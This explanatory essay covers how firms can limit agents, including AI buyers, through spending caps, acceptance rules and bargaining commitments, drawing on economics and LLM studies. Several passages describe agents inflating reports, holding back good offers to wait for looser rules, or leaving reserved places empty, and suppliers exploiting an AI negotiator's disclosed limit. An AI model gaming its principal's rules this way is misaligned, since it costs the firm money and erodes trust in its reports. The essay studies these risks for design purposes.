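Language models have so far been much more candid than Crawford and Sobel's adviser. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, put eight models in the sender's role and collected 39,569 messages. Each model saw the state, its own bias and the payoff rule, and typically reported the state plus its bias. With a bias equivalent to $100 in the service contract, 99.5% of the models' reports were within $20 of that sum. With a bias equivalent to $1,200, their messages carried about 4.5 times as much information as the most informative equilibrium allows. The pooled figures leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which often broke the required format. Telling the models to maximise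 their own payoff instead of being honest made almost no difference.

People in laboratory experiments also often reveal more than the theory predicts, but an adviser that always adds the same amount is especially easy to correct. A firm that knows the amount can subtract it, so taking advice works better than giving the agent full freedom or setting the best cap.

But the test gave the models little reason to behave otherwise. Hasani Balyani and colleagues estimated the receiver's correction from the models' own messages, so the correction automatically removed any constant padding, and the sender gained nothing from it. A firm that always subtracts $1,000 would be easier to exploit, because the agent could add $2,000 in response. Some of the models could probably act strategically if they gained from it. When the prompt gave the number of ranges in the equilibrium, the four reasoning models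 stated a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias, while the other four almost never did. The researchers say their results do not show what the models would do when vagueness would benefit them.

Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, rewarded the adviser for getting its way. Their adviser was a simple learning program, not a language model, that kept a running estimate of how much reward each message earned in each state. They simulated biases equivalent to $1,000 and $2,000 in the service contract. The program never settled on a fixed language. It used the same message for all the highest states, and for lower states it kept inflating its reports while the receiver kept adjusting. Both sides still did better than in the best Crawford–Sobel equilibrium. However, the receiver always knew how the program was currently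 reporting. Calvano and colleagues suspect that a receiver who adapts more slowly would learn less, and a firm that buys one contract a year would adapt very slowly.

Even with an honest adviser, the firm has to know how far the adviser leans toward overspending. If the firm subtracts $1,000 when the true lean is $2,500, it spends $1,500 too much, which is still better than the $2,500 overspend if the agent decides. If it subtracts $2,500 when the true lean is $1,000, it spends $1,500 too little, which is worse than the $1,000 overspend if the agent decides. In general, correcting honest advice is better than letting the agent decide if the firm gets the direction of the lean right and its estimate is less than twice the true figure.

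### If the firm knows something the agent does not

In the standard case, the agent has all the relevant knowledge, but users often know things about their own needs that their agents do not. Suppose the firm is about to either open or close an office, which will move the right amount up or down by $2,000. The firm knows which it will do, but the agent considers the two equally likely. An agent with full freedom then misses by its $1,000 lean and also by the $2,000 adjustment, so its typical error rises to $2,236. If the firm keeps the decision, it hears "low" or "high" as before and makes the adjustment itself, so its typical error stays at $1,756, even with a fully strategic adviser.

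In this example, advice is better than full freedom once the adjustment exceeds about $1,440, and better than a $19,000 cap once it exceeds about $1,490. With a smaller lean, the firm needs less private knowledge for advice to be the better choice. With a lean of $100, an adjustment of about $570 is enough.

The firm could instead tell the agent about the office, which would restore the case for delegation if the agent acted on the news. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that it always would. Park tested whether GPT, Claude and Llama would change their recommendations in 20 business scenarios when the context gave them a legitimate reason to. Alignment training, in which a developer steers a model towards chosen values, made Llama much less willing to switch. The commercial models were at least comparably rigid. Park's scenarios involved matters such as physical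 safety and honesty, on which developers train models to hold firm, so a buying agent may well adjust more readily to news about an office. The firm can easily test this by asking for a recommendation with and without the news and checking whether the figure moves by the right amount.

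## When is a simple spending cap the wrong limit?

The $19,000 cap for the service contract is based on three assumptions: the agent already knows the right amount, it has only one figure to settle, and the supplier will sell whatever the agent picks. If any of these is wrong, the firm may need a different kind of limit rather than a higher or lower cap.

### An agent that has to do research first

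Suppose the agent starts out knowing no more than the firm. It has to search the repair logs and quotes for the right amount, and sometimes it doesn't find it. Ball and Gao's main model covers this case. The firm announces which purchases it allows, and the agent then decides how much effort to put into research. More effort raises the chance that the agent learns the right amount. If the research fails, the agent knows only that every amount between $10,000 and $20,000 is equally likely. The firm sees neither the effort nor the result.

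An agent that leans $1,000 high and has learned nothing wants to spend $16,000, and a $19,000 cap lets it. Now suppose the firm also bans every purchase between $15,000 and $17,000. The uninformed agent is equally far from both ends of the gap, and Ball and Gao assume that it then takes the one the firm prefers, which is $15,000. (The firm could make sure of this by moving the upper end to $17,001.)

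The gap helps the firm in two ways. An uninformed purchase now does the firm 8.33 points of harm on average instead of 9.33. Ignorance also becomes worse for the agent, so it has more reason to do the research. By the agent's own standard, knowing the right amount is now worth 9.00 points instead of 8.07. But an informed agent that wants to spend $15,800 or $16,300 has to choose an amount at one end of the gap instead, which does the firm about 0.07 points of harm on average.

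The next table assumes that research succeeds with probability 1 − *e*^(−*g*/8), where *g* is the number of points the agent gains by knowing the right amount. This is one of Ball and Gao's cases, converted to the service contract's units. The last row shows approximately the best set.

| What the agent may spend | Chance that it learns the right amount | What it spends if research fails | Typical error |
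|---|---|---|---|
| Any amount | 65% | $16,000 | $1,985 |
| Up to $19,000 | 64% | $16,000 | $1,989 |
| Up to $15,000, or $17,000 to $19,000 | 68% | $15,000 | $1,826 |
| Up to $14,400, or $17,600 to $19,500 | 73% | $14,400 | $1,785 |

The $19,000 cap is now very slightly worse than no cap, because it reduces the agent's gain from discovering that the right amount is high. The best set of permitted amounts therefore has a higher cap as well as a gap. This set is hard for the firm to stick to, because when research fails, the agent spends $14,400 even though both sides would then prefer $15,000. If the firm allowed $15,000, the agent would have less reason to do the research next time.

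With equal odds and squared losses, the best set of permitted purchases always has a gap for leans of up to $2,500. For larger leans it may be a plain cap, low enough to exclude the purchase the agent would make without doing research. Ball and Gao also find that when research is very expensive, the firm should sometimes add one isolated purchase to the set, so large that neither side thinks it right in any state. Only an agent that has learned that the right amount is very high will choose it, and having it available makes research more worthwhile.

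### Why a slight lean can help

An unbiased agent and the firm both want to spend $15,000 when research fails, so the firm can penalise the agent for being uninformed only by banning the purchase the firm itself would want. If the agent prefers to spend slightly more than the firm does, the firm can ban the agent's preferred amount and still allow its own. Ball and Gao prove that, as long as research is not too expensive, some slightly biased agent serves the principal better than an unbiased one.

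In the example, a slightly biased agent reduces the typical error only a little, from about $1,715 with an unbiased agent to about $1,695 with one that leans $360 high. That lean is close to ideal for the example's research cost, and the ideal lean never exceeds about $450 at any research cost that Ball and Gao plot. On this evidence, a firm has no reason to seek a biased agent, though it might reasonably choose not to spend much on removing the last few hundred dollars of lean.

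How much of this applies to an AI buyer depends on why it is uninformed. The incentive effect requires an agent that weighs the effort of research against the benefit of knowing. A firm that controls its agent's computing budget can instead pay for more research, or require the agent to open every log before it buys. The other effect doesn't depend on effort. Ball and Gao cite work by Semenov (2018) in which the agent's chance of knowing the state is fixed, and the best set still has a gap because the gap leads an uninformed agent to a less biased choice. But the agent has to recognise that it is uninformed. The gap won't stop an agent that misreads the logs and confidently concludes that $18,300 is right.

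The gap also relies on there being a middling purchase that an uninformed agent would choose by default. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) studies a setting with no such safe choice. Banning the option most likely to be right makes the agent learn more in that setting, but it also rules out that option when it turns out to be right, and the principal never gains from the ban.

### How an agent keeps to its price and loses on the deal

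Most purchases have several terms, and an agent with a limit on only one of them can still make concessions on the others. Suppose a firm needs 20 laptops, each worth $1,300 to it. Any additional laptop is worth only $600, and each week of waiting beyond the first costs the firm $500. The firm tells its agent to pay no more than $1,000 per laptop.

| Deal | Within the price limit? | Total price | Gain to the firm |
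|---|---|---|---|
| 20 laptops at $1,080, in 1 week | No | $21,600 | $4,400 |
| 20 laptops at $1,000, in 8 weeks | Yes | $20,000 | $2,500 |
| 30 laptops at $980, in 5 weeks | Yes | $29,400 | $600 |
| 20 laptops at $900, in 4 weeks | Yes | $18,000 | $6,500 |

The price limit rules out the first deal and allows two worse ones. A supplier that wants to clear its stock or serve other customers first will lower its price in exchange for a larger order or a later delivery, and an agent that measures its success by price will accept.

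Separate limits on every term would prevent this but also block good trades. If the firm insists on delivery within two weeks, it loses the fourth deal, which is the best. It does better with one limit on an adjusted cost, which is the total price plus $500 for each week beyond the first, minus $600 for each laptop beyond 20. The four deals then have adjusted costs of $21,600, $23,500, $25,400 and $19,500, and a limit of $22,000 admits only the two best.

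This works because the firm knows what a week's delay costs it. Often only the agent knows such things, and the firm then faces the original problem of how much discretion to give the agent, but over several decisions instead of one.

### One limit for several decisions

*Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (Kleiner, 2022) works out the best limits when an agent privately knows the right figure for each of several decisions. Suppose the firm buys two service contracts, one for its computers and one for its phones. The right amount for each is equally likely to be anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and the two amounts are independent. The agent is equally biased toward overspending on both.

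With separate limits, an agent that leans $5,000 or more gets no discretion, and the firm orders $15,000 of each. Kleiner shows that the firm can do better by fixing the total at $30,000 and letting the agent divide it. The lean no longer matters, since the agent can't spend more on one contract without spending less on the other. The agent therefore prefers to spend more where the need is greater, as the firm does.

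If the right amounts are *s*₁ and *s*₂, in thousands of dollars, the agent spends 15 + (*s*₁ − *s*₂)/2 on the first contract. The error on each contract is 15 − (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/2. The agent's lean does not appear in this formula, so the typical error per contract is $2,041 however large the lean becomes, compared with $2,887 for two fixed orders.

For a smaller lean the choice is less clear:

| Agent's lean on each contract | Typical error with the best separate caps | Best cap on the total | Typical error with that cap |
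|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $931 | $36,000 | $954 |
| $2,500 | $2,041 | about $31,500 | $1,792 |
| $5,000 | $2,887 | $30,000 | $2,041 |

When the agent leans only $1,000, a cap on the total does slightly worse than separate caps on the two contracts. Kleiner proves that for any lean below $5,000, the best set of allowed spending choices has a curved boundary. Along it, the amount the agent must cut from one contract to spend another dollar on the other keeps changing. This set does better than both arrangements in the table, but few firms would want to write it into an agent's instructions.

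Linking decisions helps more as their number grows. With a fixed total for *n* independent contracts, the typical error is $2,887 divided by the square root of *n*, or $913 for ten contracts. Kleiner reports Frankel's (2016) more general result that, under suitable limits on a weighted sum, the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero as the number of independent decisions grows. An agent that makes many similar purchases may therefore need only an overall budget, even if the firm would not trust it with any single purchase.

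In Kleiner's model with squared losses and constant leans, such a budget must weight each decision in proportion to the agent's lean on it. Any other weights either restrict the agent in the wrong direction or leave it free in a direction where it disagrees with the principal, and a further cap would then help. The price limit on laptops has this fault because it puts all the weight on price and none on delivery. But to set the weights correctly, the firm would have to measure its agent's lean on every term, and it may struggle to measure even one.

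Linking also depends on the decisions being fairly independent. If a bad year for computers is always a bad year for phones, both contracts should grow or shrink together, so permission to shift money between them is useless and the typical error goes back to $2,887. In *Prior-Free Delegation*, McGovern, Napp and Zheng (2026) study a principal who knows neither the odds for each decision nor how the decisions are related, and who judges every rule by its worst case. They show that she gains nothing from linking when the two sides' preferences have a similar form in each decision. In their proof, the worst case is that all the states move together. A firm with years of purchasing records can check whether its own decisions are related in this way, while one entering a new market has a good reason to keep its limits separate.

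### A price ceiling for each quantity

In *Delegated Contracting* (Thereze and Vaidya, 2026), unlike in the cases so far, only the supplier knows its own costs. An organisation leaves procurement to a division. The division knows how much each unit is worth, but it values units more highly than the organisation does, perhaps because it ignores what else the money could buy.

Since the division doesn't know the supplier's costs, it offers a menu of quantities, each with a total price. A supplier with low costs picks a large order, and one with high costs picks a small order or declines to sell. The more the division wants to buy, the more generous the menu it would like to offer.

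The main result needs several assumptions:

- The organisation and the division make no payments to each other.
- What a unit is worth tells nobody anything about the supplier's costs.
- The division never values a unit less than the organisation does, and the difference does not shrink as units become more valuable.
- Both sides' benefits rise in proportion to the quantity.
- The odds of each value satisfy a standard technical condition, which equal odds meet.

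Thereze and Vaidya then find that the organisation should set the most generous menu it will permit and let the division offer whichever menu it likes best up to that limit. A very keen division has to offer the most generous menu. Below the limit, the organisation should not interfere, because both of them want to pay the supplier as little as possible for any expected quantity.

Suppose a division buys days of engineering work and is equally likely to value a day at anything from $0 to $1,500, while the organisation values it at 80% of that. The supplier's cost for *n* days is equally likely to be anything from 5*n*² to 10*n*² dollars, so costs rise faster than the quantity. The top menu should be the one a division would choose if it valued a day at $1,000. The same balance applies as for the simple cap. When the limit binds, the division values a day at $1,250 on average, and the organisation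 values it at 80% of that, or $1,000.

The organisation can set a maximum total price for each quantity, without inspecting the menus, and leave everything else unrestricted. In this example the ceiling is $4,000 for 20 days, about $22,900 for 50 days and about $66,700 for 100 days. A division that values a day at $1,200 would like to pay up to $24,250 for 50 days. The ceiling prevents this, but a single spending cap of $66,700 would allow it.

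These ceilings work as well as controlling the whole menu if the supplier's costs rise faster than the quantity and high costs are at least as likely as low ones. If low costs are much more common, a division that is keen to buy can stay within the ceilings and still buy more than the organisation intended. It does this by leaving medium-sized orders off the menu, so that many suppliers that would have chosen one choose a large order instead.

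Thereze and Vaidya's result still holds when several suppliers compete, which makes it more useful for ordinary purchasing. But a supplier in their model can only choose from the menu or refuse. It can't make a counter-offer, hold out for more or try to find out what the division is allowed to pay.

### The advantage of being unable to concede

When the other side also bargains, a limit can change the offers the agent receives. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) argued that a negotiator can gain from having less authority. He wrote that in bargaining "weakness is often strength, freedom may be freedom to capitulate".

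In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, the seller would accept $15,000, and both sides know these figures. Any price in between is better for both than no sale, so each can expect the other to give way. If they split the difference, the price is $17,500. Now suppose the buyer's board of directors authorises its agent to pay $16,000 "but not a cent more", and the directors cannot meet again for several months. The seller must choose between $16,000 and no sale, so it takes the $16,000. The buyer pays $1,500 less than if they had split the difference, because its agent could not offer more.

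Schelling applied the same logic to unions and trade talks. A union leader who has stirred up the members to expect $2 an hour can't settle for less, and management knows it. American trade negotiators can hold firm if the law limits their concessions and Congress won't reconvene in time to change it. The limits that stopped American negotiators from matching a European offer in 1961 and 1962 could have made the Europeans offer more on another occasion.

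The seller has to know about the restriction and believe that it will last. Otherwise, it is what Schelling calls "a needless surrender of flexibility". This is a difficulty for an AI agent because the firm can usually rewrite its limit in seconds, and a supplier that knows this can refuse $16,000 and wait. The supplier may also try to get the limit lifted. Schelling noticed this problem with a buyer who bets that he won't pay more than $16,000, because the seller can offer the other party to the bet a modest sum to cancel it. With an AI buyer, the supplier may only need to email the firm's manager. To get the benefit, the firm would need a limit that the supplier can check and that the firm cannot easily lift, such as a fixed sum paid in advance into an account that the agent cannot top up.

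Even a credible restriction can make the buyer lose a worthwhile deal. Suppose the buyer would pay up to $20,000 and doesn't know the seller's lowest price, which is equally likely to be anywhere from $12,000 to $20,000. An agent that can pay exactly $16,000 saves the buyer $4,000 if the seller accepts, which happens half the time, so the average gain is $2,000. No other fixed price does better. An unrestricted agent that always splits the difference also gains $2,000 on average, and it never loses a worthwhile deal. The restriction helps when the buyer has a good idea of what the seller will accept. It can also help against a seller so tough that an unrestricted agent would get much less than half of the gains.

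Sellers can use the same tactic. If the seller's agent may not go below $17,000 and the buyer's may not go above $16,000, there is no sale, although any price between $15,000 and $20,000 would have suited both principals. Two firms that each give an AI agent a rigid limit for sensible reasons can lose a sale this way without intending to.

Schelling's evidence was mostly his own experience. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalls that the idea came to him in graduate school and that he then saw it at work during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. Later research supports both the advantage and the danger. *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining* finds in a theoretical model that a seller can gain substantially by imposing a minimum price on her intermediary, if their contract binds her. Sloof and von Siemens (2015), in *Decision Initiation, Decision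 Implementation, and the Allocation of Decision Rights*, cite an experiment by Fershtman and Gneezy in which principals got better bargaining results through delegates, even though they openly paid those delegates to make unfair offers. But Schotter et al. (2000), in *Bargaining through agents*, note that people who bargain face to face in the laboratory nearly always reach efficient deals, and they blame the use of agents for the frequent breakdowns outside the laboratory.

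Partial commitment can be worse than either full commitment or none. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (2022) shows that a player who can rule out only some of her actions may end up worse off than if she could not commit at all.

### What it costs to reveal a limit

Schelling's buyer gains by revealing a maximum of $16,000 because he then pays $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. If his agent reveals the $20,000 instead, the seller can demand that price, and the buyer pays it and loses the $2,500 he would have gained from an even split.

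AI negotiators face this problem whenever the other side asks for their limit. In one test from *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), an agent has to sell a used car for an owner who asks $15,000 and would reluctantly accept $12,000. The buyer opens by asking for the lowest price the seller would take. A candid answer could cost the owner up to $3,000. In *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a scripted counterpart offers exactly the agent's worst acceptable price as soon as the agent discloses it, and then refuses to move. Real counterparts may take less advantage of a disclosed limit for now, since the same work notes that today's language models often fail to exploit a limit they know. A firm should not count on this, because a supplier can write the scripted strategy into its own software in a few lines of code.

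Controlling an agent's lean and improving its bargaining position therefore require different limits. The $19,000 cap on the service contract has to leave room for a large purchase, but a supplier that learns of it may ask that much for a $14,000 package. A public limit of $14,500 might get that package cheaply, but it would prevent the agent from buying anything larger. The firm can keep the general cap secret and set a second, public limit for a single negotiation once the agent has established how large a contract the firm needs and roughly what suppliers will accept. The second limit must be binding, because if the agent can quietly go up to $19,000 after announcing $14,500, a supplier that holds out will eventually discover this, and later suppliers will have no reason to believe the next announcement.

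## Which offers should an agent be allowed to accept?

An agent that shops around can choose only among the offers it finds. The firm usually sees only the offer the agent brings back, but it can still set an acceptance rule, a limit set in advance on which offers the agent may take.

The obvious rule is to let the agent accept any offer that the firm prefers to no deal. For a purchase, this means letting the agent pay up to the firm's reservation price, the highest price at which the firm would still rather buy than not. But an agent with several such offers may pick one that the firm barely wants. A stricter rule can prevent that but may leave the firm with no deal.

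### Two offers and an agent with the opposite taste

Suppose the agent finds two offers. The firm's gain from each, compared with no deal, is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10,000, and the two gains are independent. The agent always prefers the offer that is worse for the firm, but would rather bring back either one than neither.

If the firm searched for itself, it would take the better offer, worth $6,667 on average. With no rule, the agent takes the worse one, worth $3,333 on average.

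Now suppose the firm accepts only offers worth at least *t*, on a scale where 1 stands for $10,000. There are three possibilities:

- Both offers qualify, with probability (1 − *t*)². The agent brings the worse one, worth (1 + 2*t*)/3 on average.
- Exactly one qualifies, with probability 2*t*(1 − *t*). The agent has to bring it, and it is worth (1 + *t*)/2 on average.
- Neither qualifies, with probability *t*², and the firm gets nothing.

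Multiplying each value by its probability and adding them up gives an average gain of

1/3 + *t* − *t*² − *t*³/3.

This is largest when 1 − 2*t* − *t*² = 0, so the best threshold is *t* = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. If the firm sets a minimum of $4,142, it gains $5,523 on average (about 0.55 on the scale), which is 83% of what it would get by doing the search itself.

The same calculation works for more offers, if the agent always brings the worst one that qualifies:

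| Offers found | Average gain if the firm searches | Average gain with no rule | Best minimum | Average gain with that minimum | Chance of no deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $6,667 | $3,333 | $4,142 | $5,523 | 17% |
| 5 | $8,333 | $1,667 | $6,487 | $6,881 | 11% |
| 10 | $9,091 | $909 | $7,679 | $7,825 | 7% |

The rule matters more when there are more offers, because an unrestricted agent then has more poor ones to choose from.

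### Why refuse an offer that would be welcome?

With ten offers, the firm turns down a $7,000 gain. *A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2010) explains why this can be sensible. In the model, only the agent knows which projects are available. The principal decides in advance which kinds of project to permit, and she can check the project that the agent picks but not the others.

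An earlier version, Armstrong and Vickers (2008), starts from company mergers. Suppose a competition authority wants to maximise the total benefit to firms and consumers, and it permits any merger that raises this total. A firm with two possible mergers will propose the more profitable one, even if the other has a larger total benefit. If the authority instead permits only mergers that don't hurt consumers, the firm may propose the better merger. But this rule also blocks some beneficial mergers when the firm has no alternative.

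In the two-offer example, raising the minimum from $0 to $100 loses the firm almost nothing, because it excludes only offers worth very little. In about 2% of searches, the worse offer falls below $100, and the agent then usually has to bring the other one, which is worth about $5,000 on average. This raises the firm's average gain by $99. As the minimum goes up, the firm loses more each time it refuses a lone offer, and at $4,142 this loss balances the benefit of getting better offers.

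Armstrong and Vickers let the principal see the agent's gain from the chosen project as well as her own. She should then demand more from projects that the agent likes more, since banning one of these can send the agent to any of the projects it likes less. In one of their examples, the agent's gain is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the principal's is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1, and the two are unrelated. If the principal cares only about her own gain and the agent finds *m* projects on average, she should accept a project that gives the agent *u* only if it gives her at least

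*mu*/(4 + *mu*).

With an average of four projects, the minimum is 0 for a project that gives the agent nothing, 0.33 for one it likes moderately, and 0.5 for its favourite kind. With an average of twelve, the last two figures rise to 0.6 and 0.75. The principal can be more lenient if projects that are good for the agent tend to be good for her too.

Companies often set a hurdle rate, the minimum expected return a project needs for approval. The theory implies that when managers choose which projects to put forward, a chief executive should not generally approve every project that earns more than the cost of capital. Barry, Carlin and colleagues (2024), in *Project Development with Delegated Bargaining*, give a second reason for a high hurdle. In their model, a high hurdle gives the company a bargaining advantage, which can be worth more than the projects the company loses.

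All of this requires the firm to commit to its rule. If an agent reports finding no acceptable offer, the firm may be tempted to relax the rule, and an agent that expects this can hold back a good offer and wait.

### Half the value of searching for oneself

To find the best minimum in the example, the firm had to know that the agent's taste was the opposite of its own. *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (Kleinberg and Kleinberg, 2018) shows that a firm can do fairly well without knowing the agent's taste. With a suitable minimum, it gets on average at least half of what it would get by looking through the same number of offers itself and taking the best.

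The proof uses an older problem about a gambler who sees random prizes one at a time and must take each prize when it appears or lose it for good. A prophet who knew all the prizes in advance would take the largest. Prophet inequalities are results that bound how far the gambler falls behind the prophet. Samuel-Cahn proved in 1984 that a gambler who takes the first prize above a well-chosen threshold gets at least half as much as the prophet on average.

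An agent's preferences work like an order of arrival. If the agent's offers are lined up from its favourite to its least favourite, the agent brings back the first one that meets the firm's minimum. The gambler would take the same offer if the offers arrived in that order. Because the gambler's guarantee holds for every order, the firm's guarantee holds whatever the agent prefers.

The firm should set its minimum, *m*, at a level that the best offer has an even chance of reaching. (If some values are especially common, it may have to choose between accepting "at least *m*" and "more than *m*".) Call the amount by which an offer exceeds *m* its excess, and count the excess as zero if the offer falls short. The argument then has three steps:

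1. The best offer is never worth more than *m* plus the excesses of all the offers. So if *E* is the average total excess, the firm would get at most *m* + *E* on average by searching for itself.
2. At least one offer qualifies half the time, and the agent then brings one worth at least *m*. This contributes *m*/2 to the firm's average gain.
3. If only one offer qualifies, the agent has to bring it, however little it likes it, and the firm gets the whole excess. For any given offer, the chance that none of the others qualifies is at least one half, and it doesn't depend on what that offer is worth. This contributes at least *E*/2.

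The firm therefore gets at least (*m* + *E*)/2, which is at least half of what it could get by searching for itself.

In the two-offer example, this method sets the minimum at $7,071. The firm's average gain is $4,226, which is more than the guaranteed $3,333 but less than the $5,523 it gets with the best minimum. The agent returns without a deal half the time. The method protects the firm whatever the agent's tastes, so a firm that knows something about its agent can usually do better with a different minimum.

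No rule can guarantee the firm, in general, more than half of what it would get on average by searching for itself. Suppose one offer is certain to be worth $1,000, while a second has a 1% chance of being worth $100,000 and is otherwise worthless. The agent always prefers the safe offer. The firm would get $1,990 on average by searching for itself. If the firm accepts the safe offer, the agent always brings it, and the firm gets $1,000. If the firm refuses the safe offer, it gets $100,000 1% of the time, which is also $1,000 on average.

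### What the firm needs to know

The guarantee is useful for AI agents because their preferences are hard to predict, and a firm that sets a minimum value doesn't have to know them. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) connects delegated search directly to shopping agents. It used 1,000 trials in each product category, shuffling the products' positions on the page, to study what different models buy and why.

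The guarantee also holds for an AI buyer that accepts the first qualifying offer it meets. The gambler does the same, so the firm still gets, on average, at least half the value of the best offer a full search would have found.

The firm does need to know how many offers the agent will consider and how their values are spread. Kleinberg and Kleinberg conclude that knowing how hard the agent has searched matters more than knowing how much it likes its proposal. In the example with uniform gains, a firm that expects two offers and sets a $4,142 minimum gets $5,050 on average if the agent finds ten, when it could have had $7,825. A firm that expects ten offers and sets a $7,679 minimum gets only $3,606 on average if there are two, when it could have had $5,523. According to *Algorithmic Delegated Choice*, a firm with a single agent cannot guarantee any fixed share if it doesn't know how values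 are spread.

Extra knowledge about the agent improves the guarantee. If all offers come from the same continuous distribution and the agent's taste is unrelated to the firm's gains, the guaranteed share rises to 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%. If the firm can also see the agent's gain from its proposal, for instance because the seller discloses the agent's commission, the share approaches 74.5% as the number of offers grows. As in Armstrong and Vickers's model, the firm achieves this by requiring a larger gain for itself from offers that the agent likes more.

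Kleinberg and Kleinberg also cover searches in which the agent must pay to find out whether each option is available. To score an option, the firm should divide the cost of checking by the chance that the option is available, then subtract the result from the option's value. A $5,000 gain that is available half the time and costs $200 to check scores $4,600. By setting a minimum score, the firm is again guaranteed at least half of what it would get by searching for itself, after costs. If the agent can check only a limited number of options, the guarantee falls to about 32%.

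### Offers that expire

The guarantee assumes that the agent can see every offer before it decides, but flight prices often change and job candidates often take other jobs before then. In *Delegated Online Search*, Braun, Hahn and colleagues (2022) study an agent that must either propose an offer when it appears or lose it.

They give an example with two rounds. The first offer is worth 8 to the principal a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise, and the agent gets 3 from it either way. The second is always worth 4 to the principal, but the agent gets 16 from it a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise. If the principal searched for herself, she would take the first offer when it was worth 8 and otherwise wait, for an average of 5. An agent free to choose always waits, because it gets 5.5 on average from the second offer and only 3 from the first. The principal then gets 4.

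The principal does best to refuse the offer that would give the agent 16, even though it is worth as much to her as the alternative. The agent then has no reason to turn down a first offer worth 8, and if she also refuses first offers worth 1, her average rises to 4.25. If she can't see the agent's gains, she can't apply this rule, and her average is at most 4.

With *n* offers, the principal may get only a share of order 1/*n* of what she would get by searching herself. She can always secure that much by letting the agent accept offers only from the most promising round. The worst case arises when the agent's possible gains differ so much that it keeps waiting for a larger one. If the agent may make *k* proposals, or can see *k* rounds ahead, the share rises to order *k*/*n*.

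Limits on how much the agent's gains can vary help more. If its largest possible gain is at most *A* times its smallest, a principal who can see the agent's gains can secure a share of order log log *A*/log *A*, however many offers arrive. If she never learns these gains and knows only *A*, the share falls to order 1/*A*. The guarantee also improves if the principal and agent value each offer similarly. When their values are always within a factor *B* of each other, the share is at least of order 1/log *B* if the principal can see the agent's gain, and of order 1/*B* if she can't. An AI agent that gains about as much from one purchase as from another therefore has little reason to let good offers expire.

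### Values that the firm cannot check

An acceptance rule works only if the firm can tell what an offer is worth. Bechtel and Dughmi (2020), in *Delegated Stochastic Probing*, use the example of a recruitment agency and assume that each proposal comes with easily checked proof, such as a candidate's CV. The proof has to come from the candidate or the seller, not the agent.

If the firm can't check values, it can only permit or forbid whole options, and the guarantee disappears. *Simple Delegated Choice* (Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart, 2022) gives an example. Suppose there are ten suppliers, each with a 10% chance of bringing the firm $10,000 and otherwise worth nothing. The agent has a fixed ranking of the suppliers, which matters more to it than any difference in their value to the firm. Whichever suppliers the firm permits, the agent picks its favourite among them, and the firm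 gets $1,000 on average. If the firm searched for itself, it would get about $6,500 on average.

In such cases, no list of options can come close to the result of searching, so Khodabakhsh and colleagues instead compare against the best list the firm could have drawn up. They assume that the firm knows how far the agent leans towards each option. If the options' values are independent, forbidding every option above a certain lean gives at least a third of what the best list would. But if the agent also has an outside option of uncertain value that the firm can't forbid, such as letting an existing contract renew, this cutoff can do arbitrarily badly compared with the best list.

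Correlated values also weaken the result for such lists and undermine Kleinberg and Kleinberg's guarantee. The third step of their proof requires independent offers. If the whole market rises and falls together, a valuable offer tends to appear alongside many others that qualify, so the agent is seldom forced to bring it. A firm in such a market should adjust its minimum to current conditions if it can observe them without relying on the agent.

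*Delegation with Costly Inspection* (2025) studies a principal who must pay to check what a proposal is worth, and an agent who may misreport that value if the principal is unlikely to check. In this setting, no rule can guarantee a fixed share of the best offer's value, although some rules do well against a less demanding standard.

### Asking to see more

A principal who knew the agent had exactly two offers could require it to show her both, then take the better one. Armstrong and Vickers point out that this fails when she doesn't know how many offers there are, or when the agent can invent extra ones. A firm with an AI buyer may be better placed if its shopping software records every page the agent opens and the agent can't edit the record. The firm can then count the offers and check a few the agent rejected. But reading the whole record would take much of the time the firm hoped to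 save.

Using several agents can also help. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* reports that when agents have similar sets of options and each gains only if the principal picks its proposal, her guaranteed share approaches 100% as the number of agents grows. This result depends on competition, which five copies of one model may not provide, since they may have the same preferences and may not care which copy's proposal the firm picks.

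### Buying or hiring several at once

Two papers from November 2026 extend the guarantee to agents that bring back a set of items. *Optimal Matroid Prophets against Almighty Adversaries and Delegation* (Abdi, Banihashem and colleagues, 2026) covers constraints such as a maximum number of hires, or one hire per department. It raises the guaranteed share from a quarter to a half, the best possible.

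Their rule reserves places as well as setting minimums. Suppose a firm has two vacancies and three candidates. The agent prefers two safe candidates, who are worth 1 each. The third has a one-in-four chance of being worth 12 and is otherwise worthless. Without a rule, the agent always brings the two safe candidates, and the firm gets 2. If the firm accepts at most one safe candidate, the agent fills the other place with the risky one whenever that one is worth 12. The firm's average rises to 4, compared with 4.75 if it knew the risky candidate's value and made the choice itself.

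The agent's tastes can depend on the firm's values in any way, but the firm's values must be independent across items. The agent must also gain something from every item. Otherwise it might break the rule by leaving the reserved place empty, as an AI agent would if it stopped after filling the easy vacancy.

A shared budget is harder to handle, because one expensive item can crowd out several cheap ones. *Improved Downward-Closed Delegation Bounds* (Abdi, Banihashem and colleagues, 2026) raises the guarantee for such problems from about 11% to just over 41%, and shows that it can't reach 50%. In one of its examples, which has five items, the firm can earn at most 10 on average with any fixed list of acceptable bundles, but would earn 20.22 with perfect hindsight. Part of the difficulty is that the firm should refuse one of the bundles only if an item outside it is good, but it can't see the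 items the agent left out.

The rule that guarantees 41% takes considerable computation to find. A single minimum on the bundle's total value still guarantees 30%, and an ordinary firm could use it.

### Writing the rule down

A person who sends an agent shopping or hiring would need to specify at least the following:

| The rule needs | Buying a laptop | Hiring a bookkeeper |
|---|---|---|
| A way to score any offer | $1,300, minus the price, minus $50 for each hour of battery life below ten | Marks out of 100 on a work test |
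| What happens without a deal | Keep the old laptop | Advertise again next month |
| The number of offers to examine | 40 current listings | 20 applicants |
| A minimum score | $300 | 75 marks |
| Evidence for the score | The seller's specification and final price | The test paper, marked by the firm |
| How long offers last | Until the end of the week | Two weeks after the interview |

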